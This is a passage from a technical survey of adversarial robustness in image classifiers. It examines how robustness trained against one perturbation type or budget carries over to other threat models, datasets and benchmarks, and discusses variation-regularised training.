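Each classifier resists attacks bounded in one norm and fails under the other. Neither masks its gradients, because the gradient of the score is the weight vector at every point, and following it leads straight to the boundary. If every picture had the same score as the one in the table, the first classifier would have 100% accuracy under every competent L2 attack and 0% under every competent L-infinity attack. Attacks within each threat model would agree perfectly, but the classifier's robustness to L2 attacks would not carry over to L-infinity attacks at all.

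The weights also determine which norm is the harder test. The ratio $\|w\|_1/\|w\|_2$ can range from 1 to about 55, and the L2 budget is about 15.9 times the L-infinity budget. If the ratio is above 15.9, a classifier that withstands the L-infinity attack on a picture also withstands the L2 attack on it. Below 15.9, the reverse is true. A classifier that puts equal weight on $k$ values has a ratio of $\sqrt{k}$, so its robustness carries over from L-infinity to L2 if it uses more than about 254 values, and from L2 to L-infinity if it uses fewer.

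A classifier can also resist both attackers. With all weights equal to 1, a score of 97 is enough. The norms conflict only if no feature in the data reliably gives a score that high.

### Data that force a choice

Tramèr and Boneh (2019) proved in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* that data of this kind exist, using an artificial task from Tsipras and colleagues. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One feature, $x_0$, equals the label with probability $p_0$ and has the opposite sign otherwise. Each of the other $d$ features follows a normal distribution with mean $y\eta$ and variance 1, where $\eta=\alpha/\sqrt{d}$ and $\alpha$ is a constant. Each of these $d$ features is almost useless alone, but their sum is informative.

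Suppose that $p_0$ is 95%, $d$ is 10,000 and $\alpha$ is 2, so $\eta$ is 0.02. For the label +1, the sum of the weak features has a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign is correct 97.7% of the time. One attacker can change every feature by up to $2\eta$, or 0.04. Another can make any changes whose sizes add up to at most 2.

| Classifier relies on | No attack | L-infinity changes of 0.04 | L1 changes of 2 |
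|---|---|---|---|
| The strong feature $x_0$ | 95% | 95% | 0% |
| The sum of the weak features | 97.7% | 2.3% | 97.6% |

The L1 attacker can flip $x_0$ but barely moves the sum, while the L-infinity attacker shifts the sum by 400 but barely moves $x_0$. Tramèr and Boneh proved that any classifier, whatever combination of features it uses, has an error rate of at least 50% averaged over the two attackers, which is no better than always answering +1.

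The proof can use the fact that the two attacks can make inputs with opposite labels indistinguishable. When the label is +1, the L-infinity attacker can lower all the weak features until they have the same distribution as those of an input labelled −1, and leave $x_0$ alone. When the label is −1, the L1 attacker can flip $x_0$ and leave the weak features alone. The two kinds of altered input then have the same distribution, so any answer the classifier gives is wrong for one of the labels. The same holds with the labels swapped.

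A similar theorem covers L-infinity changes and small rotations or shifts. Tramèr and Boneh arranged the features in a grid and let the spatial attacker move $x_0$ to any of $N$ positions, for example 49 for shifts of up to 3 pixels in each direction. A classifier that ignores $x_0$ withstands the spatial attack but not L-infinity changes. The average error across the two attacks is at least 1/2 minus a term proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$.

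Tramèr and Boneh acknowledge that these distributions are much simpler than real data. The theorems show that robustness doesn't always carry over to other perturbations, but experiments are needed to find out how often it does on photographs.

### Training on one kind of change and testing on another

Their own experiments on CIFAR-10 used L-infinity changes of up to 4/255, L1 changes of up to 2000/255, and rotations of up to 30 degrees with shifts of up to 3 pixels. They trained one network on each kind of change, and others on pairs of changes by running both attacks on each training image and using the more damaging result.

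The network trained on L-infinity changes had 71.0% accuracy under them. It classified only 16.4% of the pictures correctly under both L-infinity and L1 attacks, and only 8.7% under both L-infinity attacks and rotations. The network trained on rotations had 0.0% accuracy under L-infinity changes. But the network trained on L1 changes had 53.4% accuracy under L-infinity changes, so at these budgets robustness carried over much better from L1 to L-infinity than from L-infinity to L1.

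Training on both kinds of change helped, but the jointly trained network did not match both specialists. It classified 61.1% of pictures correctly under both L-infinity and L1 attacks, whereas a single network that matched both specialists could have reached up to 66.2%. For L-infinity changes and rotations, joint training gave 65.7%. The jointly trained networks reached 100% accuracy on their training pictures, and Tramèr and Boneh suggest that they may have memorised more because they found no features robust to both kinds of change.

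An attacker can also mix the two kinds, for example by rotating a picture part of the way and using the rest of the allowance for pixel changes. This lowered the 65.7% to 56.0%, although every mixture used only part of each budget. Mixing L-infinity and L1 changes had a smaller effect, from 61.1% to 58.0%. That fits another of the paper's theorems, that such mixtures give an attacker no advantage against a linear classifier.

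A network trained on handwritten digits with L-infinity changes of up to 0.3 seemed to resist L1 and L2 changes too, because its accuracy stayed high under gradient attacks, but decision-based attacks broke it. With all attacks counted, its accuracy under L2 changes was 11.3%. Tramèr and Boneh traced the problem to the network's first layer, where filters did not respond until a pixel rose above a threshold. Most pixels in a picture of a digit are black, and the L-infinity attacker could not raise them that far. An L1 or L2 attacker can, by concentrating on a few pixels, but the gradient is zero below the threshold, so PGD doesn't find these changes. Because a network can be robust in one threat model and mask its gradients in another, a claim that robustness has carried over requires checking for masking again in the new threat model.

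In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019), Kang, Sun and colleagues found similar failures on ImageNet's larger photographs. They recommended testing against several kinds of perturbation, each at several sizes.

### Larger and smaller budgets

Changing the perturbation budget is the mildest way to change a threat model. True robust accuracy cannot rise as the budget grows, so its value at 8/255 is a guaranteed minimum for smaller budgets but not for larger ones.

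Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, trained networks at five L-infinity budgets and tested each at all five, with 20-step PGD as the default attack. The table below shows the CIFAR-10 accuracies for ResNet-18, with one row per network and one column per test budget.

| Training budget | 0 | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
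| 0 | 95.09% | 57.86% | 8.94% | 0.14% | 0.00% |
| 1/255 | 93.09% | 86.80% | 76.80% | 51.01% | 20.50% |
| 2/255 | 91.11% | 85.81% | 79.28% | 61.39% | 28.68% |
| 4/255 | 88.51% | 83.92% | 78.61% | 65.51% | 36.57% |
| 8/255 | 84.07% | 80.27% | 75.82% | 65.71% | 43.10% |

The network trained at the same perturbation budget used in testing usually performs best. It did so in 24 of 30 comparisons across three image datasets and two architectures. In the other six, the best network had been trained at the next larger budget.

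Hou and Liu conclude that robustness learned at one budget generalises poorly to others. Their figures strongly support this when the test budget is larger than the training budget. The network trained at 1/255 scored 20.50% at 8/255, less than half the accuracy of the specialist (the network trained at the test budget). "Poorly" seems too strong when the test budget is smaller. The network trained at 8/255 was 6.5 points behind the specialist at 1/255, 3.5 points behind at 2/255 and slightly ahead at 4/255. Its largest loss, 11 points, was on unaltered pictures.

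Hou and Liu propose a network that receives the attacker's budget as an extra input and adjusts its internal signals accordingly. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, it beat the best specialist at every budget except zero, where it was 1.2 points behind. With a larger network on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, it scored 21.82% at 8/255, compared with 39.61% for the specialist. In practice the attacker's budget is unknown, so the network's usefulness depends on how well it works when it is given the wrong budget. They report that it transfers well under such mismatches.

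### Six unfamiliar threat models

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *OODRobustBench*, tested whether better robustness under one threat model generally goes with better robustness under others, which experiments with a few networks can't show. They used 706 models and about 60,700 evaluations. "OOD" stands for "out of distribution", meaning that test conditions differ from training conditions. The models include 396 CIFAR-10 models trained on L-infinity changes of up to 8/255, 239 CIFAR-10 models trained on L2 changes of up to 0.5, and 56 ImageNet models trained on L-infinity changes of up to 4/255. The other 15 had different training aims.

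Each model faced six threat shifts, that is, tests on ordinary pictures under a threat model other than the one used in training. For the CIFAR-10 L-infinity models, the six were:

- a larger L-infinity budget of 12/255;
- L2 changes of up to 0.5;
- colour changes, made by an attack called ReColor;
- small spatial distortions, made by an attack called StAdv;
- two perceptual attacks, PPGD and LPA.

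For each shift, the researchers plotted each model's accuracy in the unfamiliar test against its accuracy in the familiar one and fitted a straight line. They report $R^2$, the share of the variation between models that the line accounts for. It is 1 if all the points lie on the line and 0 if the line has no predictive value.

Robustness in one Lp norm predicted robustness at another budget or in another Lp norm, with $R^2$ above 0.7 in every setup. Changing the budget weakened the relationship less than changing the norm did. L-infinity robustness also predicted robustness to colour changes well, but it only weakly predicted robustness to the perceptual attack PPGD. Among the CIFAR-10 L-infinity models, its $R^2$ with robustness to the other perceptual attack, LPA, and to the spatial attack, StAdv, was close to 0. So if one of these models scores 70% at 8/255 and another scores 50%, there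 is little reason to expect the first to resist small spatial distortions better.

The levels also differ greatly. The table shows some of their CIFAR-10 results for networks trained in different ways. The third column gives the average accuracy on the two unfamiliar Lp tests, and the last gives the average on the colour, spatial and perceptual tests.

| Training attack | L-infinity, 8/255 | Other Lp tests | Colour, spatial and perceptual tests |
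|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 49.4% | 45.5% | 19.1% |
| Colour | 8.5% | 18.1% | 16.4% |
| Spatial | 0.1% | 3.4% | 9.5% |
| Perceptual | 28.6% | 33.1% | 48.4% |
| L-infinity, L2, colour and spatial, averaged | 39.9% | 41.7% | 25.0% |

The first network scores similarly on the two Lp tests, at 49.4% and 45.5%, but averages only 19.1% on the other four tests. Someone who ran only the Lp tests might call it consistent across threat models without seeing that drop. The perceptual network looks much better on the other four, partly because some of them resemble its training. Li, Wang and colleagues point out that such overlap makes it hard to compare defences on "unforeseen" attacks.

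A few training methods did much better than the trend predicted. A network trained with one of them, hypersphere embedding, ranked 70th by familiar robustness, with 53.8%, but averaged 46.2% over the six threat shifts. The network that ranked first, with 70.7%, averaged 35.8%. If such results hold up, a training method can improve robustness to unfamiliar changes separately from familiar robustness. The results still need the check that exposed the digit network, because they come from gradient attacks, and a network would also score above the trend if an attack failed in the new threat model.

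Making models larger, by contrast, raised familiar robustness a good deal, but robustness under the threat shifts was well below what the trend predicted from that rise.

### ImageNet-UA

Colour, spatial and perceptual attacks are a small sample of what an attacker could do to a picture. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, 2019) introduces a broader test, ImageNet-UA. The 2023 version provides 19 attacks outside the Lp norms, 18 of them new, and uses eight for the main benchmark. These eight overlay wood-grain rings, snowflakes, coloured polygons or patterned noise, warp the picture, make parts of it blocky, shift its colour channels in strips, or alter its compressed JPEG data.

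Each attack has a set of adjustable variables $\delta$, such as the brightness of individual snowflakes, and a function $A(x,\delta)$ that produces the altered version of picture $x$. The attacker runs PGD on these variables and keeps them within a budget. Developers may not train on the test attacks. A human study checked that the pictures remain recognisable at the medium strength used for the main results.

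The benchmark's score, UA2, is the mean accuracy over the eight attacks:

$$\mathrm{UA2}=\frac{1}{8}\sum_{A}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_A,f),$$

where $\varepsilon_A$ is the budget for attack $A$ and $f$ is the model. Because this is an average, the last column of the table adds each model's accuracy under the attack that hurt it most. The L-infinity column is for PGD at 4/255.

| Model | Clean | L-infinity | UA2 | Lowest of the eight |
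|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, large, no adversarial training | 86.1% | 15.3% | 27.7% | 14.2% |
| ViT-base, trained on L-infinity 4/255 | 76.8% | 57.1% | 25.8% | 8.1% |
| ConvNeXt-base, trained on L-infinity 4/255 | 76.1% | 58.0% | 22.3% | 2.5% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, no adversarial training | 87.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50, trained on L2 5 | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% | 0.3% |
| ResNet-50, trained on L-infinity 8/255 | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% | 0.7% |
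| ResNet-50, no adversarial training | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 0.0% |

Adversarial training clearly carries over to some extent. It raised the ResNet-50's score from 1.6% to 10.0% or 13.9%, although the training included none of the eight attacks. Kaufmann and colleagues also found that Lp robustness correlated with UA2 across their models. But DINOv2, which has the highest UA2 in the table, had no adversarial training and learned from a very large collection of unlabelled pictures. (Another table in the paper gives its L-infinity accuracy as 27.7%, the same as its UA2 score, so this may be a copying error.) ConvNeXt-V2-large has no L-infinity robustness but scores nearly twice as high on UA2 as the ResNet-50 trained on L-infinity changes. The models also differ in size and training data, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial training, but it does show that a high average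 on unfamiliar attacks can come from something other than Lp robustness.

Kaufmann and colleagues also recommend L2 training as a stronger baseline than L-infinity training, because it averaged 13.9% across eight attacks, compared with 10.0%. But the whole advantage comes from the JPEG attack, on which the L2 network scored 39.7% and the L-infinity network 6.9%. Without that attack, the averages are 10.2% and 10.4%. On CIFAR-10, L2 training scored 45.8% and L-infinity training 41.5%, but the two were nearly equal, at 51.2% and 51.5%, when the researchers used a much larger set of synthetic training images.

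Some additions to adversarial training helped more. PixMix, which blends training pictures with complex patterns, scored 15.0% alone on the CIFAR-10 version of the benchmark, but adding it to L-infinity training at 4/255 raised the score of that training from 37.3% to 45.1%. On a smaller version of ImageNet, training on perceptual changes scored 26.2%, against 22.6% for the best Lp training. Adding variation regularisation, which penalises large changes in a model's features, raised the perceptual training score to 29.5%.

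ImageNet-UA has no equivalent of the specialist networks that MultiRobustBench uses to calibrate difficulty, so an accuracy of 2.5% under the polygon attack could mean that the model is weak there or that hardly any model could do well. The scores are good for comparing models but are a poor guide to how much robustness a model loses between L-infinity changes and snow.

### Pre-training and network design

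Since DINOv2 did so well without adversarial training, pre-training may affect how far a network's robustness carries over. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) examines this for developers who have few training images and therefore start from a pre-trained network. It covers 40 such networks, two adversarial training losses, three ways of adapting a network and six image datasets, for a total of 1,440 combinations. The training attack always used L-infinity changes of up to 4/255.

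The researchers then tested each resulting model on unaltered pictures, on L-infinity, L2 and L1 changes using AutoAttack, and on common corruptions such as blur and snow. Some of their findings were:

- Convolutional networks, which build up a picture from small neighbouring patches, generally did better than attention-based networks, which can compare distant parts of a picture directly.
- With enough computing power for thorough adaptation, ordinary supervised pre-training on large labelled collections gave the best results.
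- With little computing power, networks that had already had adversarial pre-training were clearly best, but this advantage shrank in larger networks.
- TRADES did better than standard adversarial training overall, especially for large networks.

All these models were trained on the same L-infinity perturbations, so the differences in their robustness to unfamiliar perturbations came from other choices.

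The ranking of network designs seems to depend on the setting. Li, Wang and colleagues found that a vision transformer, which is an attention-based network, exceeded their trend by more than any other design they tested. In the ImageNet-UA results, an attention-based network trained on L-infinity changes also beat a convolutional one trained at the same budget, by 25.8% to 22.3%. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* concerns fine-tuning on small collections, which may explain why its ranking differs.

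The study's tests are also fairly close to its training. One of the five uses the training threat model, one uses unaltered images, and the two unfamiliar adversarial tests use Lp norms, for which OODRobustBench found robustness most predictable. None of the adversarial tests uses spatial, colour or perceptual changes. The study covers only image models and leaves language models, which need different design and training choices, to separate research.

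### The same attack on other data

A model with generalisable features should also work on pictures that differ from its training data. Li, Wang and colleagues tested this by keeping the threat model used in training and changing the pictures. They used 23 such changes, which they call dataset shifts. Eight are alternative datasets, four for CIFAR-10 and four for ImageNet. For example, CIFAR-10.1 contains new pictures from the same source as the originals, and CIFAR10-R contains artistic renditions of the same kinds of object. The other 15 are corruptions such as noise, blur, fog and reduced contrast, each applied at five strengths.

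AutoAttack would have taken too long for so many tests, so they were run with MM5, an attack that is about 32 times as fast. On the public RobustBench models, accuracies measured with MM5 differed from those measured with AutoAttack by 0.16 points on average.

For most dataset shifts, robust accuracy on the original pictures predicted robust accuracy on the new ones with $R^2$ above 0.9. Accuracy on unaltered pictures was a poor predictor of robust accuracy under the shifts, and on CIFAR-10 the two had no evident correlation.

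Accuracy can drop a lot even when the correlation is strong, because $R^2$ measures how close the points lie to a line, regardless of where the line runs. Two models from the CIFAR-10 L-infinity leaderboard illustrate this. Their accuracies on other data are averages over the dataset shifts, with the corruptions and the alternative collections each contributing half.

| Model | Robust accuracy, original pictures | Robust accuracy, other data | Drop |
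|---|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked network, from Wang and colleagues (2023) | 70.7% | 44.4% | 26.3 points |
| FGSM-trained network of Wong and colleagues | 43.3% | 25.3% | 18.0 points |

A straight line through these two points has a slope of about 0.7. If every other model lay exactly on it, $R^2$ would be 1 and robust accuracy on the original pictures would perfectly predict the models' ranking on other data, but every model would still lose many percentage points there.

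The better models lost more points of robust accuracy, which the researchers describe as a sign of diminishing returns from current progress. But the top network kept 63% of its robust accuracy and the weaker one kept 58%, so the better model did not lose a larger share. A roughly proportional loss is enough to produce the larger drop in points.

Part of the drop comes from ordinary mistakes, since the top network's accuracy on unaltered pictures fell from 93.2% to 76.0% on other data. The attack also overturned a larger share of the network's correct answers. Of the pictures it classified correctly when unaltered, it still classified about 76% correctly under attack on the original data, compared with about 58% on other data.

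Li, Wang and colleagues used the fitted lines to estimate the best result that current methods could achieve. They extended each line to a hypothetical model with 100% robust accuracy in the familiar test:

$$\text{ceiling}=\text{slope}\times 100+\text{intercept}.$$

The line through the two models above gives a ceiling of about 65%, close to the 66% they obtained from the full collection. Their results for both kinds of shift were:

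| Models | Average drop, other data | Ceiling, other data | Average drop, other threat models | Ceiling, other threat models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity | 18 points | 66% | 18 points | 52% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 20 points | 71% | 42 points | 35% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity | 27 points | 43% | 22 points | 52% |

The L2 models faced a harder set of attacks than the L-infinity models, so the 42-point drop doesn't show that L2 training produces less general robustness than L-infinity training. The tests of the L2 models included L-infinity changes of 8/255 and L2 changes twice as large as the training budget. The tests of the L-infinity models included L2 changes of 0.5 and L-infinity changes one and a half times as large as the training budget.

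The ceilings are also less certain than the drops. The best CIFAR-10 L-infinity model in the comparison had 70.7% robust accuracy, and the line may not stay straight from there to 100%. A ceiling for threat shifts is especially doubtful because it averages over attacks such as StAdv, for which the line has almost no predictive value. The researchers say that the accuracy of a prediction depends on $R^2$ and that methods well above the trend could exceed the prediction.

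The averages hide big differences between shifts. CIFAR-10 L-infinity models lost 38 points on the artistic renditions, 32 under reduced contrast and 30 in fog. For ImageNet models in fog, the slope was only about 0.1, so a 10-point improvement on ordinary photographs would correspond to a gain of about 1 point in fog. Correlations were weaker for noise, fog, contrast and some of the more unusual collections, and weaker still when the researchers left out poorly performing models. For those shifts, robustness under familiar conditions is therefore least useful for comparing the better models, which are the ones developers would most want to choose between.

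Individual models can also fail in ways that their robust accuracy on the original pictures doesn't predict. A network trained with a method called HAT ranked 22nd on those pictures, but its robust accuracy fell by 46 points under Gaussian noise, compared with an average drop of 9. It ranked 57th when both kinds of shift were included.

A model's ordinary accuracy can carry over to new data even if it has almost no adversarial robustness. CARD-Deck, the leading method on RobustBench's separate leaderboard for common corruptions, classified 83.5% of pictures correctly under the dataset shifts, more than any of the leading L-infinity models. Under L-infinity attack, its accuracy was 1.0% on the original pictures and 0.5% on the shifted ones.

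## What it means for a feature to be stable

What CARD-Deck has learned generalises to changed pictures, where it keeps most of its accuracy, but not to attacks, where it loses nearly all of it. Judging whether a robust model has learned generalisable features therefore requires defining a feature and saying what it should generalise to.

### Useful and robustly useful features

The usual definitions come from Ilyas and colleagues, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They consider two classes, with labels $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, and define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an input into a single number. They shift and scale each feature so that it has mean 0 and variance 1 over the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$. A feature is $\rho$-useful, for some $\rho>0$, if it correlates with the label:

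$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[y\cdot f(x)\big]\ \ge\ \rho.$$

It is $\gamma$-robustly useful, for some $\gamma>0$, if the correlation survives when an attacker makes the worst permitted change to every input:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big]\ \ge\ \gamma.$$

A useful, non-robust feature helps classify ordinary pictures, but an attacker can make its correlation with the label negative. The classifier in this framework multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and outputs the sign of the total. The last layer of a deep network works the same way, so Ilyas and colleagues treat its inputs as the network's features.

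A feature can be robust only relative to a particular threat model $\Delta$, because $\Delta$ is part of the definition. Suppose the data contain equal numbers of ships and frogs, and one pixel value $v$ is 0.6 in every ship picture and 0.4 in every frog picture. The feature $f=(v-0.5)/0.1$ is 1 for ships and −1 for frogs, so its usefulness is 1, the highest possible. Its robust usefulness, the left-hand side of the second formula, depends on what the attacker is allowed to do.

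| Permitted changes | Robust usefulness | Is the feature robust? |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity changes of up to 8/255 | 0.69 | Yes |
| L2 changes of up to 0.5 | −4 | No |
| Any change to the other pixels | 1 | Yes |
| A shift of one pixel up, down, left or right | −0.88 | No |

The last row assumes that each neighbouring value is 0.4 or 0.6 at random, whatever the picture shows.

Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, gives a general formula for features that are weighted sums of pixel values:

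$$\text{robust usefulness}=\text{usefulness}-\varepsilon\,\frac{\|a\|_*}{\sigma}.$$

Here $a$ is the list of weights and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the weighted sum before scaling. As with the two invented linear classifiers, the norm $\|a\|_*$ is $\|a\|_1$ against an L-infinity attacker and $\|a\|_2$ against an L2 attacker. For a single pixel, both norms equal 1 and $\sigma$ is 0.1, so the loss is ten times the budget. A feature is fragile if it varies little in the data compared with how far an attacker can move it.

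Ilyas and colleagues prove a similar result for two classes that follow normal distributions. With the total variance fixed, an ordinary classifier is least vulnerable to L2 changes when the data vary equally in all directions. Adversarial training makes the classifier less sensitive to some directions, even if those directions help it classify ordinary data. Ilyas and colleagues describe this as imposing a prior, a preference for certain features that comes from the chosen threat model, not the data.

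Because the definitions use averages, a few large values can hide many errors. If an attack leaves $y\cdot f$ at 3 on 10% of the pictures and at −0.1 on the rest, the average is 0.21 and the feature counts as robust, although its sign is wrong on 90% of the pictures. *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?* (2022) avoids this by counting how often the sign is right.

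Goh found another problem: a robust feature can become non-robust through contamination. Suppose a robust feature has a usefulness of 0.8, which an attack can lower by 0.2, and an uncorrelated feature has no usefulness, which an attack can lower by 10. A mixture of 0.8 times the robust feature and 0.6 times the useless one has a usefulness of 0.64. If the attacker can move both at once, its robust usefulness is 0.64 − 0.16 − 6 = −5.52. The mixture is useful but non-robust, and all its usefulness comes from the robust feature. Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definitions allow this, but reply that their experiments rule it out as an explanation of their results. The example is still a reason not to dismiss a network's internal feature as uninformative just because an attack can reverse it.

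Not every adversarial example depends on a non-robust feature. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses the term "adversarial bugs" for those that exploit a flaw in one network's weights rather than a pattern in the data. A model can therefore have low robust accuracy because it relies on non-robust features in the data or because training happened to leave flaws in its weights.

### Four ways to generalise

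Suppose pixel $v$ is in a top corner and is brighter in ship pictures because ships usually appear against the sky. Whether this feature generalises depends on how new pictures differ from the training pictures.

| What is new | What changes in the definition | Does the corner pixel still work? |
|---|---|---|
| Samples | Nothing, since the new pictures also come from $\mathcal{D}$ | Yes |
| Perturbations | The threat model $\Delta$ | Yes for L-infinity changes of 8/255, no for L2 changes of 0.5 |
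| Data distribution | $\mathcal{D}$ | Not for ships photographed at night |
| Task or learning method | The label $y$, or how the learner finds and combines features | Not for telling cargo ships from sailing boats |

Robust accuracy on a test set measures how well a model handles new samples under one threat model. It also guarantees a minimum accuracy under smaller threat models, but not under any others. For example, a model that relied on the corner pixel would keep 100% accuracy under every L-infinity attack at 8/255 but fail on photographs taken at night.

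Features don't need to be robust to generalise to new samples. Ilyas and colleagues trained classifiers on data in which only non-robust features predicted the label, and these classifiers still did fairly well on ordinary test images. Researchers who want to know whether a feature generalises therefore have to measure that separately from its robustness. *Non-Robust Features are Not Always Useful in One-Class Classification* (2024) adapts the definitions to assess usefulness and robustness on different distributions.

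### A bound on the gap between threat models

In *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022) study how much a model's loss can rise when the attacker has more options than the developers trained for. Earlier work had bounded the rise for new samples, but they knew of no such bound for new threat models. They call the training threat model the source, $S$, and the attacker's threat model the target, $T$, and assume that $T$ contains everything in $S$ and more. $L_S(f)$ and $L_T(f)$ are the model's expected losses under the worst perturbation that each threat model allows.

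They split the model into a feature extractor $h$, which turns a picture into a list of numbers, and a top classifier $g$, which turns those numbers into class scores. Variation measures how far an attacker can move the features:

$$\mathcal{V}(h,N)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{x',\,x''\in N(x)}\big\|h(x')-h(x'')\big\|_2\Big],$$

where $N(x)$ is the set of permitted versions of the picture $x$ and the average is over all pictures. If $h$ is the corner-pixel feature, its variation under L-infinity changes of 8/255 is 0.63, twice the loss in robust usefulness, because one version can move up while the other moves down.

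The theorem also needs two Lipschitz assumptions, which limit how fast a function's output can change. The first is that moving the features by a distance $d$ changes the class scores by at most $K_g d$. The second is that moving the scores by $d$ changes the loss by at most $K_\ell d$. The proof has four steps.

1. For any picture, the worst loss in $T$ minus the worst loss in $S$ is at most the largest difference between the loss at some point in $T$ and the loss at some point in $S$.
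2. That difference is at most $K_\ell$ times the distance between the class scores at the two points.
3. The distance between the scores is at most $K_g$ times the distance between the features.
4. Both points are in $T$, because $T$ contains $S$, so the distance between their features is at most the largest distance in $T$. Averaged over all pictures, this is the variation.

The result is

$$L_T(f)-L_S(f)\ \le\ K_\ell K_g\,\mathcal{V}(h,T).$$

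If the features barely move anywhere in the target threat model, the loss can't rise much. However, step 4 makes the bound very loose. If $S$ and $T$ were identical, the true gap would be zero, but the bound would still be positive. Dai and colleagues prove a tighter version that uses the distance in feature space from each point in $T$ to the nearest point in $S$, which falls to zero in that case.

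Developers who don't know the target can't calculate $\mathcal{V}(h,T)$. They can measure the variation under their own threat model, and an expansion function $s$ connects the two:

$$\mathcal{V}(h,T)\ \le\ s\big(\mathcal{V}(h,S)\big)\quad\text{for every extractor } h \text{ under consideration}.$$

The function $s$ must increase with its input, the source variation $\mathcal{V}(h,S)$, and approach zero as that variation does. If such a function exists, replacing $\mathcal{V}(h,T)$ with $s(\mathcal{V}(h,S))$ gives a bound that shrinks as developers make the features more stable under the changes they know about.

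An expansion function doesn't always exist. If $S$ contains only the unaltered picture, every extractor has zero source variation, which implies nothing about its behaviour under attack. The same problem arises if $S$ allows only changes in brightness and $T$ also allows rotations, because an extractor's output can be unaffected by brightness and still change a lot under rotation. For linear extractors that do not stretch some directions vastly more than others, Dai and colleagues prove that a linear expansion function connects an Lp threat model to its union with another. In the simplest case, doubling the budget exactly doubles the variation.

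They have no such proof for deep networks, so they measured source and target variation on 315 snapshots from 15 training runs and drew the lowest straight line through the origin that stayed above all the points. Such a line exists for any finite set of points with non-zero source variation, so the informative finding is that the slopes between L-infinity and L2 threat models were fairly small. This may not apply to networks trained in other ways. With small spatial distortions as the source, a straight line fitted badly because target variation rose steeply near zero source variation.

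Their own figures show how loose the bound is. For a CIFAR-10 network trained on L-infinity changes of 8/255, the loss under those changes was 0.93 and the variation of the class scores was 4.90. The predicted loss at 16/255 was 12.85, which implies a slope of about 1.72:

$$0.93+\sqrt{2}\times 1.72\times 4.90\approx 12.85.$$

The $\sqrt{2}$ is $K_\ell$ for cross-entropy, and $K_g$ is 1 because the extractor here is the whole network. The measured loss was 2.44. A model that gave all ten classes equal probability would have a loss of 2.30, so a bound of 12.85 rules out very little.

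Some predictions were too low. For a network trained on L2 changes of 0.5, the predicted loss at a budget of 1 was 1.91 and the measured loss was 1.93. For another network, trained to have lower variation, the predicted loss was 1.16 and the measured loss was 1.51. A valid upper bound can't be below the true value, so either the line or the measured variation must have been too low.

The measured variation could easily be too low. Dai and colleagues estimate it by starting two copies of an image at random points in the threat model and using PGD to push their features apart. This gives a lower bound on the true variation, since a better search might push them further apart. Gradient masking can therefore make features look stable, just as it makes accuracy look high, by hindering PGD's search.

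### Training for low variation

The theorem suggests a training method. Variation regularisation, which raised the score of perceptual training on ImageNet-UA, adds a penalty to the usual adversarial loss:

$$\min_f\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\max_{x'\in S(x_i)}L(f(x'),y_i)+\lambda\max_{x',x''\in S(x_i)}\|h(x')-h(x'')\|_2\Big].$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $\lambda=0$ is standard adversarial training. The penalty doesn't use the label.

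The table shows results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Each column to the right of "Source" adds one kind of change to the source threat model, and a picture counts only if the network withstands both. The last column combines the source with all the added changes, including colour changes.

| Source | $\lambda$ | Clean | Source | L-infinity 12/255 | L2 1 | Spatial | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
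| L-infinity 8/255 | 0 | 82.83% | 47.47% | 28.09% | 24.94% | 4.38% | 2.48% |
| L-infinity 8/255 | 0.5 | 72.91% | 48.84% | 33.69% | 24.38% | 18.62% | 12.59% |
| L2 0.5 | 0 | 88.49% | 66.65% | 6.44% | 34.72% | 0.76% | 0.33% |
| L2 0.5 | 1 | 85.21% | 67.38% | 13.43% | 40.74% | 34.40% | 11.77% |

The two networks trained on L2 changes differ in accuracy by less than one point under the source threat model, but by more than 33 points when the attacker can also use spatial distortions. They would have looked equally robust no matter how many L2 attacks were used to test them. This is direct evidence against premise 3 of the argument from consistency, that robustness carries over to untested threat models. It also suggests that measuring the features could reveal a difference that source accuracy does not show.

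The gains in the last column held up over three training runs, with average accuracy rising from 2.16% to 13.35% for L-infinity training and from 0.52% to 11.58% for L2 training. But the regularised networks still fail on almost nine pictures in ten when the attacker may choose among all the changes. A ResNet-18 trained directly on all the target changes got 27.23% right. Regularisation also lowered the L-infinity network's clean accuracy by ten points, and Dai and colleagues say that it can triple the cost of training.

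The effect of combining the penalty with training on perceptual changes depended heavily on the training budget. At the smaller budget, accuracy under a combination of L-infinity, L2, spatial and colour changes rose from 2.1% to 24.9%, while accuracy under L-infinity changes alone fell from 38.8% to 31.4%. At twice that budget, accuracy under the combination rose only from 27.8% to 28.8%.

One network trained on colour changes without the penalty had 86.62% accuracy under the ten-step attack used in training, but only 39.11% when the same attack ran for 100 steps. With the penalty, accuracy under 100 steps was as high as 72.92%. The unregularised network had apparently overfitted to the short attack, so part of the penalty's benefit was greater robustness to the source threat model itself.

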